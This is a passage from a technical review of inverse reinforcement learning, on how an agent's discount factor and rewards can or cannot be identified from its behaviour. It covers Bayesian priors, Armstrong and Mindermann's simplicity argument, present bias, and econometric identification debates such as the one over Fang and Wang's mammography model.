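| Small and large reward | 0–0.2, 0.2–0.68, 0.87–1 | 0.38, 0.74, 1 | 0.1, 0.45, 0.9 | 0.30, 0.62, 0.98 |
| Cliff | 0.06–0.28, 0.28–0.52, 0.52–0.95 | 0.04, 0.44, 0.84 | 0, 0.2, 0.52 | 0, 0.31, 0.55 |

(For the grid with a small and a large reward, the paper gives the lowest true γ in the entropy experiment as 0.1 in one place and 0 in another.)

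Both algorithms always rank the experts correctly by patience, but their estimates of γ are often far from the true values. About half of the linear programme's estimates lie outside the true range. In the entropy version, eight of the nine estimates are too high and the other is exactly right, as we would expect from a score that rises with γ. The algorithm can choose higher values because it accepts approximate matches.

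No theorem guarantees the correct order. The example of the two van firms showed that a reversed order can fit the behaviour perfectly when rewards are unrestricted. Results from nine experts in three small problems are therefore limited evidence that the order will be correct in other problems.

Yao and colleagues gave the learnt rewards the same planning test as the two-expert rewards. The table shows the average share of value lost:

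| Problem | Linear programme | Entropy version |
|---|---|---|
| Toy | 0.009 | 0.21 |
| Small and large reward | 0.039 | 0.040 |
| Cliff | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In the toy problem, the naive linear programme lost 0.213, so the correction made a large difference. The entropy version did no better there than the naive programme, and Yao and colleagues attribute this to it learning the wrong reward for the starting state. In the other two problems, the estimated rewards worked well in new conditions even though the estimated discount factors were inexact. These results are useful for making a machine perform well, but they do not show that the discount factors reliably measure patience.

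In the toy problem, Bayesian optimisation with the linear programme reached the best score on the grid within 100 iterations, about a ten-thousandth of the work of a full grid search. With the entropy version, it took about 50 iterations to reach the score of the true reward and discount factors. However, the table of learnt values shows that reaching the same score does not mean finding the same discount factors.

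### Choosing between the methods

The methods differ in what they assume and in how much their answers can be trusted:

| Method | Main assumptions | Cost | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating updates | A model of choice, such as the softmax agent | Two fits per round, sometimes for thousands of rounds | The fit never gets worse, but γ may stay near its starting value |
| Nested search with a profile likelihood | A model of choice and a restricted reward | A full reward fit for every γ tried | Finds the best γ on the grid if each reward fit succeeds, and shows whether the curve is flat |
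| Giwa and Lee's gradient | The path model, known features and known transition probabilities | Predicted state visits at every step | None that γ is correct |
| Yao and colleagues' linear programme | Perfect optimisers with a shared reward, finitely many states and fully known policies | Up to two linear programmes for each set of discount factors | Any solution makes every expert's policy optimal, but its discount factors may be wrong |
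| Yao and colleagues' entropy version | Softmax experts with a shared reward | A full reward fit for each set of discount factors | An accepted solution matches the experts' feature totals approximately; γ is correct only if no other values fit |

For a single agent, nested search over a grid is usually the safest choice, because only one γ varies and the researcher can inspect the whole curve of fit against γ. With three or more experts, a fine grid quickly requires too much computation, and a guided search is needed. The researcher can then fix one expert's γ at several values, optimise the others each time, and plot the best fit against the fixed γ. The plot should use an ordinary likelihood, because a margin or a discounted entropy can have a sharp peak even when the behaviour fits every γ equally well.

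## Prior beliefs about rewards and discounting

When many pairs of reward function and discount factor fit an agent's behaviour equally well, Bayesian IRL returns a probability distribution over all of them, whereas a search algorithm returns only one. The researcher starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each reward function before any data arrive, and multiplies it by the probability that the reward function would have produced the observed choices. The product, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1, is the posterior.

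### Bayesian IRL

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the softmax rule to Q*, the Q values of a perfect optimiser. Written out in full, the posterior after observing choices D is

p(r | D) ∝ p(r) × Πᵢ [ exp αQ*(sᵢ, aᵢ) / Σₐ exp αQ*(sᵢ, a) ],

where α measures how reliably the expert picks good actions. (The paper absorbs the denominator into a constant, although it depends on the reward. A program that left it out would favour ever larger rewards.)

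The choice of prior depends on the problem. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for a researcher who knows nothing, a Laplace distribution when most rewards are close to zero, and a distribution with peaks at both ends when a few goal states matter and the rest do not. They also prove that Ng and Russell's original algorithm, which does not mention a prior, finds the most probable reward function under a Laplace prior if the expert behaves optimally and the researcher knows the whole policy.

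Their program explores the posterior by taking a random walk over a grid of reward functions. It always accepts a step to a more probable neighbour and sometimes accepts one to a less probable neighbour, so in the long run it visits each reward function in proportion to its probability. On random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, the average of the visited reward functions was substantially closer to the true reward than the result of Ng and Russell's algorithm.

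All of this takes the discount factor γ as given. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) notes that an additional prior on γ easily relaxes the assumption. The posterior then covers pairs:

p(r, γ | D) ∝ p(D | r, γ) p(r, γ).

*A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the same template to infer the reward and the expert's possibly mistaken beliefs about how the environment works. But most Bayesian IRL fixes γ. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) puts a prior only on rewards, and *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats everything as known except the reward and possibly the transition probabilities.

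### A posterior that data cannot correct

Adding γ to the formula does not make γ identifiable. In the waiting example with one delay, even unlimited data show only that γL = 2. Suppose the researcher's priors are uniform, between 0 and 1 for γ and between 2 and 10 for L.

A large but finite record confines the pair to a narrow band around the curve γL = 2. At a given γ, L lies within a small distance ε/γ of 2/γ, so the band is five times as wide at γ = 0.2 as at γ = 1. The posterior density for γ is therefore proportional to 1/γ. Because L must be between 2 and 10, γ must be between 0.2 and 1, and its posterior mean is 0.8 / log 5, or about 0.50.

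Other priors for L give other answers from the same data:

| Prior for L | Possible γ | Posterior mean of γ |
|---|---|---|
| uniform from 2 to 10 | 0.2 to 1 | 0.50 |
| uniform in log L, from 2 to 10 | 0.2 to 1 | 0.60 |
| uniform from 2 to 4 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.72 |

None of these researchers changed the prior for γ. They only disagreed about the reward, and unlimited data left them disagreeing about patience.

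This happens with any observationally equivalent pairs. They give the data the same probability, so the likelihood cancels when we compare them:

p(r₁, γ₁ | D) / p(r₂, γ₂ | D) = p(r₁, γ₁) / p(r₂, γ₂).

If two pairs of reward function and discount factor predict the same behaviour, and the researcher initially thought one three times as plausible as the other, it is still three times as plausible after a million observations. The posterior for γ nevertheless looks different from the prior, and a reader may wrongly treat the difference as evidence about patience from the agent's choices.

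When the data identify γ, the prior matters less as more data accumulate. With three delays, 100 choices at each delay would not outweigh even a mild prior preference for γ = 0.9 over the true value of 0.5, but 10,000 at each would outweigh all but the most extreme priors.

A uniform prior is not neutral either. With a uniform prior over the weekly discount factor, the probability that the yearly factor is above 0.5 is only 1.3 per cent.

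### Why the average pair misleads

Ramachandran and Amir prove that, when γ is known, a learner who wants to do as well as possible on average can plan for the mean reward function, because the value of a fixed policy is linear in the rewards. But *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports an earlier finding that the best policy for the mean reward may contradict the expert's behaviour.

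The linearity no longer holds when γ is unknown. Under the first prior in the table, the mean of γ is 0.497 and the mean of L is 4.97. The product of these means is 2.47 rather than 2, so an agent with these average values would wait 81 per cent of the time rather than 73 per cent.

Using the averages of γ and L can also lead to the wrong action. Suppose a machine must choose on the agent's behalf between a reward of 1 now and L in two periods. Waiting is worth γ²L, which equals 2γ for every pair that fits the data. The posterior mean of 2γ is 0.99, so the machine should take the reward of 1. Using the mean γ and mean L instead, it would value waiting at 0.497² × 4.97 = 1.23 and wait. A machine that started with the prior from 2 to 4 would value waiting at 1.44 and should wait.

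### Measured discount rates

A researcher who must rely on a prior for γ needs evidence for it, and the obvious source is experiments on human patience. Economists usually report a yearly discount rate ρ, which corresponds to a discount factor of 1/(1 + ρ). In *Time Discounting*, Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) collected every study they could find that reported a rate or the data to compute one. The rates ran from −6 per cent to infinity, and the range did not narrow over the decades. One study of choices about years of life found rates of 0 to 3 per cent, while one that offered small sums within a month found rates of at least 3,678 per cent.

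Much of this variation may have little to do with patience. Someone who prefers $100 now to $150 next year may doubt that the later payment will arrive. Someone with access to a bank should in theory compare any offer with the market interest rate, however patient they are.

The curvature of the reward function also affects estimates of γ. If a person is indifferent between $100 now and $200 in a year, the annual discount rate in dollars is 100 per cent and the implied γ is 0.5. But if the value of money grows with its square root, $200 is worth only 1.41 times as much as $100, and γ is 0.71. Frederick and colleagues knew of only one study that had measured this curvature and corrected for it, and the correction lowered its discount rates substantially. A prior for γ taken from such experiments therefore depends on an assumption about rewards.

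Newer evidence has reduced uncertainty about the average discount rate more than about the spread. *Individual discount rates* (Matousek, Havranek and Irsova, 2021) combined the results of laboratory and field experiments and corrected for journals' apparent reluctance to publish unintuitive results. The resulting mean yearly rate is 33 per cent, a discount factor of about 0.75, far below the 0.95 that econometricians often assume. The paper also found that people are less patient about health than about money, so a prior measured with cash may be wrong for medical decisions. *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang) found stronger present bias for non-monetary rewards than for money, which is another reason not to apply estimates from one to the other.

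Nationality is weak evidence of how steeply an individual discounts. *The globalizability of temporal discounting* attributes no more than 20 per cent of the variance in its discounting scores to differences between countries. A person's own past behaviour is better evidence, because differences in discounting between people are stable over time and partly heritable, according to the review *Individual Differences in Intertemporal Choice*.

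### Pooling people and asking them

A hierarchical model estimates the prior for one person's γ from other people's behaviour. It assumes that each person's γ comes from a common population distribution, and estimates that distribution along with the individual values. Suppose that hundreds of people observed at three delays have discount factors centred on 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If a new person is observed at only one delay and waits 73.1 per cent of the time, the posterior mean of their γ is about 0.78, given a wide uniform prior for L.

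That estimate comes almost entirely from the data on other people. It is reasonable if the new person resembles them, but misleading if, for example, the researcher recruited them from a savings club. Pooling also fails if the researcher observes everyone at the same single delay. The researcher can then learn how γL varies in the population, but not how γ does, however many people take part.

A researcher can also ask people directly, by offering them dated sums of money or asking what payment next year would be as good as $100 today. Frederick and colleagues mention a method that avoids the curvature of utility for money. The researcher asks people to rate how attractive the same outcome is now and after a delay, then divides the delayed rating by the immediate one. If the waiting agent rated the later reward at 8 for immediate delivery and 4 for delivery next period, γ would be 0.5 and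 L would be 4. People may not be able to give ratings proportional to value, as this method requires, and it does not work for animals.

### Inferring preferences and discounting together

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) inferred a joint posterior over an agent's preferences, discounting, beliefs and choice noise. All the priors were uniform within fixed limits. The agents discount hyperbolically, valuing a reward d periods away at 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, so they may abandon earlier plans when a temptation comes close. A "sophisticated" agent foresees this, while a "naive" one does not.

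The agents walk through a small grid of streets to find lunch. In one scenario, the agent sets off towards a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Apart from noise, the explanation under the model is a naive agent that values the café more than the doughnuts, but not by enough to resist them. In another scenario, the agent reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the shop. Here the value of the café has to be in balance with the strength of discounting, k. If the café were worth too little, the agent would have gone for doughnuts, and if it were worth a great deal relative to k, the agent could have walked past the shop without going in. The longer route therefore fits a high value with strong discounting or a lower value with weaker discounting, much as L and γ trade off in the waiting example.

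In the most striking case, the agent eats doughnuts in two of three episodes and takes the long route to the café in the other. A model that allows for time inconsistency gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café. Under a model without time inconsistency, the inferred preference is for doughnuts. The 0.59 figure rises when Evans and colleagues lower the prior probability of very noisy choices.

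They compared the model with people's judgements in three experiments:

- 120 people, told that the agent knew the area and shown earlier trips to the café, rated giving in to temptation or avoiding it as the best explanation of the first two scenarios.
- 71 people without that background wrote their own explanations. The model and the people agreed on the three leading kinds, and both put false beliefs and simple preferences ahead of time inconsistency.
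- 50 people saw the three episodes, and 54 per cent inferred that the agent preferred the café.

The last result is weaker than the closeness of 54 and 59 suggests. The two figures measure different things, a share of people and one model's degree of belief. Evans and colleagues give a margin of 7 percentage points, but if each person gave one answer, the 95 per cent margin for 50 people is about 14, so the data do not establish that a majority favoured the café. Agreement with human judges also shows that the model's assumptions are familiar, but it cannot show that they are true, because these agents had no real preferences to check against.

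### Simplicity as a prior

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a researcher without good evidence about an agent's patience can't rely on the simplest explanation of its behaviour. They split behaviour into a reward function and a "planner", any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The discount factor is part of the planner. Without restrictions on the planner, every reward function fits every policy, because a planner could ignore the reward and produce the policy anyway.

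They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and reward together. Some absurd explanations are then very simple, because a short program can build them from the policy:

- the agent wants nothing and follows the policy blindly;
- the agent cares only about the present, and gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy prescribes;
- the agent gets −1 for doing what the policy prescribes, and always picks the worst action.

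For any planner that pursues the agent's real goals, there is another that has the opposite goals but acts against them. Both produce the same behaviour, and the second planner's program is only slightly longer.

The weakest step in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is their conjecture that any sensible explanation of human behaviour is much more complex than the absurd ones. They show convincingly that human biases are complicated, but human behaviour is complicated too. If the shortest program for the behaviour itself works by combining a planner with a reward, then the absurd explanations are no shorter than the sensible one, because they have to contain that behaviour.

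The argument against relying on simplicity may also prove too much. A physicist could put the whole history of the universe into its initial conditions and make the laws of nature redundant, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. The comparison is imperfect because the purpose of IRL is to separate the planner from the reward, which someone who only wants to predict behaviour doesn't need to do.

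These objections do not rule out the mirror-image explanation, but this kind of prior may make it less likely. Each extra bit of program length halves an explanation's probability, so ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely. The number of bits the reversal adds depends on the programming language, and observing behaviour cannot determine which language is right.

Most methods for inferring γ avoid the absurd planners by assuming a softmax agent, but preferring simpler explanations still does not determine γ. A short program can use the general formula for rewards that fit a policy to convert an explanation with γ = 0.9 into one with γ = 0.5, so the two differ little in complexity. Preferring round numbers would be arbitrary, because whether a discount factor is round depends on the length of the period. A factor of 0.5 per period is about 0.7071 per half-period, while 0.64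 per period is 0.8 per half-period.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the researcher has to add normative assumptions that behaviour alone cannot supply. These are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. A prior that favours some discount factors over equivalent ones is one such assumption.

### Reporting the whole set

A researcher who cannot defend a prior can report every value that fits, as *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* did for rewards before choosing among them. In the waiting example, if the researcher knows only that L lies between 2 and 10, the identified set for γ is 0.2 to 1. The posterior mean could be almost anywhere in that interval, depending on the shape of the prior within the limits on L, so the interval describes the evidence better than any one mean.

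The same method also gives ranges for predictions. At a delay of two periods, the agent will wait between 35 and 73 per cent of the time. If L is at most 4, the range is 50 to 73 per cent.

A machine can also choose an action without first settling on one γ. For the choice between 1 now and L in two periods, waiting is worth between 0.4 and 2 to the agent. If L is at most 4, waiting is worth at least 1, so it is never the worse choice and the machine needs no prior. If L may be as high as 10, the answer depends on what the machine is trying to avoid:

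| Action | Lowest value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Take the small reward | 1 | 1 |
| Wait | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Regret is the value lost compared with the best action for the agent's true γ and L. A machine that maximises the lowest possible value takes the small reward, while one that minimises the largest possible regret waits. Waiting with probability 0.625 reduces the largest expected regret to 0.375.

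A compromise is to maximise conditional value-at-risk, which is the average value over the worst part of the posterior. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives this as an example of how a distribution over rewards can be used to limit potential losses, for instance in medicine. Over the worst tenth of the posterior, waiting is worth an average of 0.43 if the prior for L is uniform from 2 to 10, and 1.04 if it is uniform from 2 to 4, so whether to wait still depends on the prior.

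A learner that guards against the worst case still needs assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues for a learner that knows only that each reward lies between −1 and 1. Whatever policy the learner follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half the maximum possible across all policies and reward functions. A cautious learner can do much better only if the researcher can rule out some rewards, as the limit of 4 on L does here.

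## Present bias and other causes that resemble discounting

All the methods so far explain an agent's reluctance to wait by its rewards or by exponential discounting, but other causes can produce the same reluctance. The agent may expect the later reward to disappear, misjudge probabilities, or plan only a few steps ahead. It may also discount in a way that no single γ can describe, for example by giving extra weight to whatever happens today.

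### Causes other than impatience

Suppose that after each period the process ends with probability h, and the agent gets nothing afterwards. The Bellman equation becomes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ(1 − h) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

Only the product γ(1 − h) affects behaviour. An agent with γ = 0.95 and a 5 per cent risk of ending (h = 0.05) behaves exactly like one with γ = 0.9025 and no risk. To separate γ from h, a researcher has to know h or observe the agent when h changes.

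The same approach works for other causes that resemble discounting. The experimenter changes the suspected cause, keeps the agent's time preference fixed, and sees whether its behaviour changes. When the later reward is one period away, each agent in the table gets it 73.1 per cent of the time, like the waiting agent with γ = 0.5. The small reward is 1 and the later reward, L, is 4 unless the table gives another value.

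| Cause | Agent | Test | This agent waits | Agent with γ = 0.5 waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of ending | γ = 0.625, and a 20% chance that L disappears | Guarantee L | 82% | 73% |
| Mistaken belief | γ = 0.8, and thinks L arrives 62.5% of the time, though it always does | Convince the agent of the true odds | 90% | 73% |
| Shorter decision periods | γ = 0.61, and can switch to the small reward halfway | Make the agent commit at the start | 81% | 73% |
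| More noise | γ = 0.75, and noise twice as large | Pay either reward immediately | 82% | 95% |
| Short planning | No discounting, L = 2, and looks at most two periods ahead | Lengthen the delay to two periods | 73% | 50% |

A single effective discount factor describes the risk of termination only if that risk is the same for every action and in every state. If some actions are riskier than others, the agent will also go out of its way to avoid the riskier ones, which an impatient agent facing no such risk has no reason to do.

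Mistaken beliefs may fade with experience. An agent that underestimates how often the later reward arrives should wait more as it sees the reward arrive, whereas experience gives an impatient agent no reason to change. A researcher can also ask the agent what it expects.

The length of a period sets the units of γ and also determines how often the agent decides. The agent in the third row has two chances to give in. A researcher who assumes a single decision and records only whether the agent ends up with L will estimate γ at 0.5 instead of 0.61. Recording when the agent gives in would reveal the mistake.

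A constant noise level cancels out when the researcher compares three delays, but noise that grows with the delay does not. It can make an agent wait less often for distant rewards because they are harder to judge. The researcher can distinguish this from discounting by testing very long delays. As the delay grows, the noisy agent's rate of waiting approaches 50 per cent, while an impatient agent's approaches 27 per cent because it still prefers the small reward to a distant one it values at almost nothing.

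The agent that looks two periods ahead waits 73 per cent of the time when the delay is one or two periods, but only 27 per cent of the time when it is three. Real planners may not have such a sharp limit. A better test varies the number of decisions separately from the time they take, because an agent's planning depth may cover one long wait but not ten quick steps.

### Hyperbolic discounting and changes of mind

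The agents in Evans and colleagues' lunch example discount hyperbolically, giving a reward t periods away a weight of 1/(1 + kt). Psychologists studying animals in the 1960s and 1970s proposed this form, in which each extra period matters less than the one before. Economists often use a simpler quasi-hyperbolic form, with weight 1 for a reward today and βδᵗ for a reward t periods away. The agent has present bias if β is below 1, and discounts exponentially with discount factor γ = δ if β is 1.

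| Periods away | Exponential, γ = 0.5 | Hyperbolic, k = 1 | Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.625, δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

Present bias can reverse a preference as rewards come closer. In an example by the economist Richard Thaler, people who prefer one apple today to two tomorrow tend to prefer two apples in a year and a day to one in a year. If two apples are worth twice as much as one and δ is close to 1, any β below 0.5 produces this pattern. An exponential agent with constant rewards would make the same choice both times, because delaying both options by a year multiplies their values by the same number.

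Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, use a gym to show how such an agent can disagree with its own earlier plan. Membership costs 1, exercising costs 16 in the next period, and the benefit of 30 comes one period later. The agent can go home instead of joining or exercising. It discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, so at the start the full plan is worth

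−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1,

which is better than going home for 0. Once the agent has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home is better.

What the agent does depends on how it deals with this conflict:

- A resolute agent keeps to its original plan. It joins and exercises.
- A naive agent expects to keep to its plan but doesn't. It joins and then goes home.
- A sophisticated agent foresees that it would not exercise, so it never joins.

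Under exponential discounting, all three would behave in the same way. Skalse and Abate cite a proof that exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such conflicts.

A preference reversal like Thaler's doesn't prove present bias. Suppose an agent doesn't discount at all but thinks a reward is equally likely to survive each period with probability 0.9 or with probability 0.3. The chance of surviving one, two or three periods is then 0.6, 0.45 or 0.378. Each extra period reduces this chance by a smaller proportion, as in hyperbolic discounting, because a reward that has already survived is probably one of the safer ones. The agent therefore prefers 1 now to 1.5 in one period, but 1.5 in three periods to 1 in two. If the rewards are still available after two periods, it still prefers to wait for the 1.5, because it has learnt that they are probably safe, whereas a present-biased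 agent may switch to the 1. To distinguish the two, the researcher has to observe the same agent again when the earlier reward becomes available.

### Finding β in the waiting example

For a quasi-hyperbolic agent that must commit itself at the start, the log-odds of waiting n periods are

l(n) = βδⁿL − s.

At delays of one, two and three periods, the earlier formula for γ now gives δ. The researcher can then calculate s and the product βL, but not β itself. An exponential agent with δ = 0.5 and L = 4 makes the same choices at these delays as a present-biased one with δ = 0.5, β = 0.8 and L = 5. Testing more delays would not help, because β and L appear only as a product whenever the later reward is in the future.

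Making L available immediately separates them. The log-odds are then l(0) = L − s, without β, so

β = βL / [l(0) + s].

The exponential agent chooses L over the small reward 95.3 per cent of the time, and the agent with β = 0.8 chooses it 98.2 per cent of the time. The difference is hard to measure because both agents nearly always choose L. Adding a known bonus of 3 to the small reward would change the frequencies to 50 and 73 per cent, which are easier to tell apart.

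This calculation assumes that delayed and immediate payments differ only in timing. Suppose every delayed payment requires some paperwork today, which has a reward of −0.5 for an exponential agent. The three delays then give a βL of 4 and an apparent s of 1.5. The immediate choice has log-odds of 3, so the researcher calculates L as 4.5 and β as 0.89, although the agent has no present bias. Distrust can have the same effect. An exponential agent that thinks 20 per cent of promises are worthless, however soon the payment is due, makes these choices exactly as if β were 0.8.

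### Inferring the discount function from known rewards

Inferring the discount function is much easier if the researcher already knows the rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022) hold the reward function fixed and infer the discount function. Their method also requires a model of the environment and a formula for the discount function with a few unknown parameters.

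The data are the states and times at which a person switches actions. At a switch, the two actions should be equally good, so the method chooses the parameters that minimise the sum of squared differences between their Q values.

Suppose a perfect optimiser chooses between 1 now and 4 later, and switches from taking the 1 to waiting when the delay falls to three periods. If the agent discounts hyperbolically, 4/(1 + 3k) = 1 and k is 1. If it discounts exponentially, 4γ³ = 1 and γ is about 0.63. One switch fits both formulas, but a second can distinguish them. If the delayed reward is 8 instead, the hyperbolic agent switches at seven periods and the exponential agent at 4.5.

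The estimate depends on the rewards the researcher assumes. If the later reward in the first set of offers is really worth 8 to the agent, k is 2.33 instead of 1. Minimising the difference in Q values can also fail when neither action has an immediate reward, because extremely steep discounting then makes both values almost zero, and therefore almost equal, whatever the agent prefers. Restricting the parameters or using a choice with an immediate reward would prevent this.

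### Inferring rewards from a known discount function

Skalse and Abate study the opposite problem, which is how much an agent's behaviour reveals about its rewards when the researcher already knows the discount function, the noise level and whether the agent is resolute, naive or sophisticated. Their agents apply the softmax rule to planned values without anticipating their own noise. Most of their results require that the process always end within a fixed number of steps, because hyperbolic discount weights decline so slowly that the sum of discounted rewards over an endless process may be infinite.

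For naive and sophisticated agents, they prove that the policy determines the reward up to a generalised form of potential-based shaping, which leaves one number free in each state, as in the exponential case. For any choice of these numbers, the researcher can work backwards from the end of the process to find a reward that produces the same behaviour. This reward has no simple formula like the one for exponential agents, because the usual Bellman equation does not hold. Finding an equally complete description for resolute agents remains an open problem, since their choices may depend on how much time has passed as well as on the state.

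This remaining freedom becomes a problem when someone wants to use the inferred reward with a different discount function, for example to make a machine follow a person's long-term plans instead of imitating their lapses. Skalse and Abate prove that the policy then contains too little information about the reward, even with unlimited data. Their broadest result, Theorem 9, applies to all three types of agent and to any environment that ends within a fixed number of steps and in which the agent can influence the chance of reaching some state before the end. If the agent's one-period discount weight differs from γ, every reward function has an alternative that produces the same observed behaviour but different optimal policies for an agent that discounts exponentially with factor γ.

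In the waiting example, suppose waiting gives an immediate reward w and a later reward L, and the agent is hyperbolic with k = 1, so its one-period weight is 0.5. The agent behaves the same whether w = 0 and L = 4 or w = 4 and L = −4, because waiting is worth 2 in both cases. An exponential planner with γ = 0.9 would value waiting at 3.6 in the first case and 0.4 in the second, so it would wait in the first and take the small reward of 1 in the second. With γ = 0.5, it would make the same choice in both cases.

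Theorem 8 covers discount functions that agree for one period but differ later. For any such pair, the same difficulty arises in some environment with enough states for the later difference to matter. Both theorems prove that a misleading alternative exists, but not that it is plausible. A researcher who knows that waiting has no immediate reward can rule out the second pair in the example.

### Two exclusion restrictions

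When both the rewards and the discount function are unknown, exclusion restrictions can help identify them, as they do for exponential agents. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* studies sophisticated agents with unknown β and δ. If the reference action's reward is set to zero, every pair of β and δ has one set of rewards that fits the observed choices, so the researcher needs at least two exclusion restrictions to identify β and δ.

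Suppose that action a has the same immediate reward in states x and y, and that the problem has no end date. In the notation used for exponential agents, the difference between the log-odds of a in the two states is

βδ D (I − δ[βP₀ + (1 − β)Pₑ])⁻¹ m,

where Pₑ is the table of transition probabilities under the agent's own policy. With β = 1, this becomes Abbring and Daljord's equation for exponential agents. The extra term with Pₑ arises because the agent foresees that its later choices will differ from the ones it would now prefer.

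The firm whose van has three ages shows why one restriction isn't enough. If new and middle-aged vans run equally well, an exponential firm must have a γ of about 0.89. But a sophisticated firm with β = 0.95 and δ = 0.956 would make the same choices. Every β from about 0.92 to 1 fits these choices when paired with some δ below 1.

A second restriction gives another equation in β and δ. In a problem with J states and no end date, at most J² pairs (β, δ) satisfy both equations, unless the equations share a factor (for example, when one is a multiple of the other). In a problem that ends in period T, the limit is (T − tₐ)(T − t_b), where tₐ and t_b are the periods in which the two restrictions apply.

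We need at least three periods to infer the present-bias parameter β and the discount factor δ separately. One period before the end, the agent gives the last period a weight of βδ, so we can infer only that product from its choices. Two periods before the end, it gives the next two periods weights of βδ and βδ², and the ratio of the second weight to the first is δ.

β and δ are hard to estimate separately, even when two restrictions identify them in principle. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov simulated a three-period problem with β = 0.8 and δ = 0.5. Given the exact choice and transition probabilities, their method recovered both values. When they generated 100 data sets, using a million agents, the estimates of the product βδ stayed close to 0.4, but the separate estimates spread out along the curve of pairs with that product. An exponential model fitted to the simulated data gave a discount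 factor of 0.40, so a researcher who ignored present bias would have mistaken βδ for δ.

They also applied the method to margarine purchases. Households that get used to one brand have a reason to think about its future price. The exclusion restriction is that a rival brand's price may help predict later prices but does not affect how much a household enjoys the brand it buys today. This gave 3,400 usable pairs of states. An earlier study of the same data had estimated an exponential discount factor of only 0.41 per week. They report that β and δ were again hard to separate, but omit the estimates because the data have not been cleared for release.

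The difficulty arises because these restrictions measure preference reversals only indirectly. The paper suggests looking for agents that pay to limit their own future choices. In the gym example, the sophisticated agent would pay up to 1 at the start for a contract that forced it to exercise. The naive agent would see no need for one, so refusing such a contract is not evidence against present bias.

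### The mammography study

Present bias is a natural explanation for putting off medical tests, because the discomfort is immediate and the benefit comes later. In *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, Fang and Wang (2015) studied women's decisions about whether to have mammograms, to measure both present bias and naivety. Their model has a third parameter, β̃, which is the present bias a woman expects to have in future. If β̃ equals β, she is sophisticated. If β̃ is 1 while β is lower, she is completely naive, and skips the test this year expecting to behave patiently next year. Values in between make her partially naive.

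Fang and Wang used exclusion restrictions to identify all three parameters and the rewards. In Proposition 2, they claim that enough of these restrictions identify every parameter for almost all data sets that the model can generate. After a correction to the count, "enough" means at least four, which gives more equations than unknowns.

Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"*, argue that Fang and Wang's proposition does not bear on identification. Its proof uses the transversality theorem. When there are more equations than unknowns, the theorem implies, under certain conditions, that no parameter values fit the data, for almost every conceivable data set. Fang and Wang reason that the true values must fit because their data came from the model, and conclude that no others do. But every data set that the model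 can generate is an exception to the theorem's result, so the theorem does not show whether one set of parameter values fits such data or many do.

Abbring and Daljord illustrate the gap in Fang and Wang's proof with, as one example, a model that has two unknowns, a₁ and a₂, and predicts that three observed numbers will each equal a₁ + a₂. Almost any three numbers contradict the model because they are not all equal. If they are equal, they determine the sum, but infinitely many pairs of a₁ and a₂ have that sum. Fang and Wang's argument would nevertheless imply that only the true pair fits. Abbring and Daljord also point out that Fang and Wang never check one of the theorem's conditions, although checking it would not repair the argument.

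Abbring and Daljord's criticism, to which Fang and Wang do not appear to have published a reply, applies to the proof and does not show that the mammography model is unidentified. Abbring and Daljord's later paper with Iskhakov says that the model is possibly identified. It also describes a study of insecticide-treated bed nets by Aprajit Mahajan and colleagues, who proved point identification for partially naive agents in a three-period model with a particular set of restrictions. Abbring and Daljord's comment describes identification of Fang and Wang's more general model as an open question. A good fit to the mammography data is therefore not enough to show how naive or present-biased the women were, since other values of β, β̃ and δ might fit equally well.
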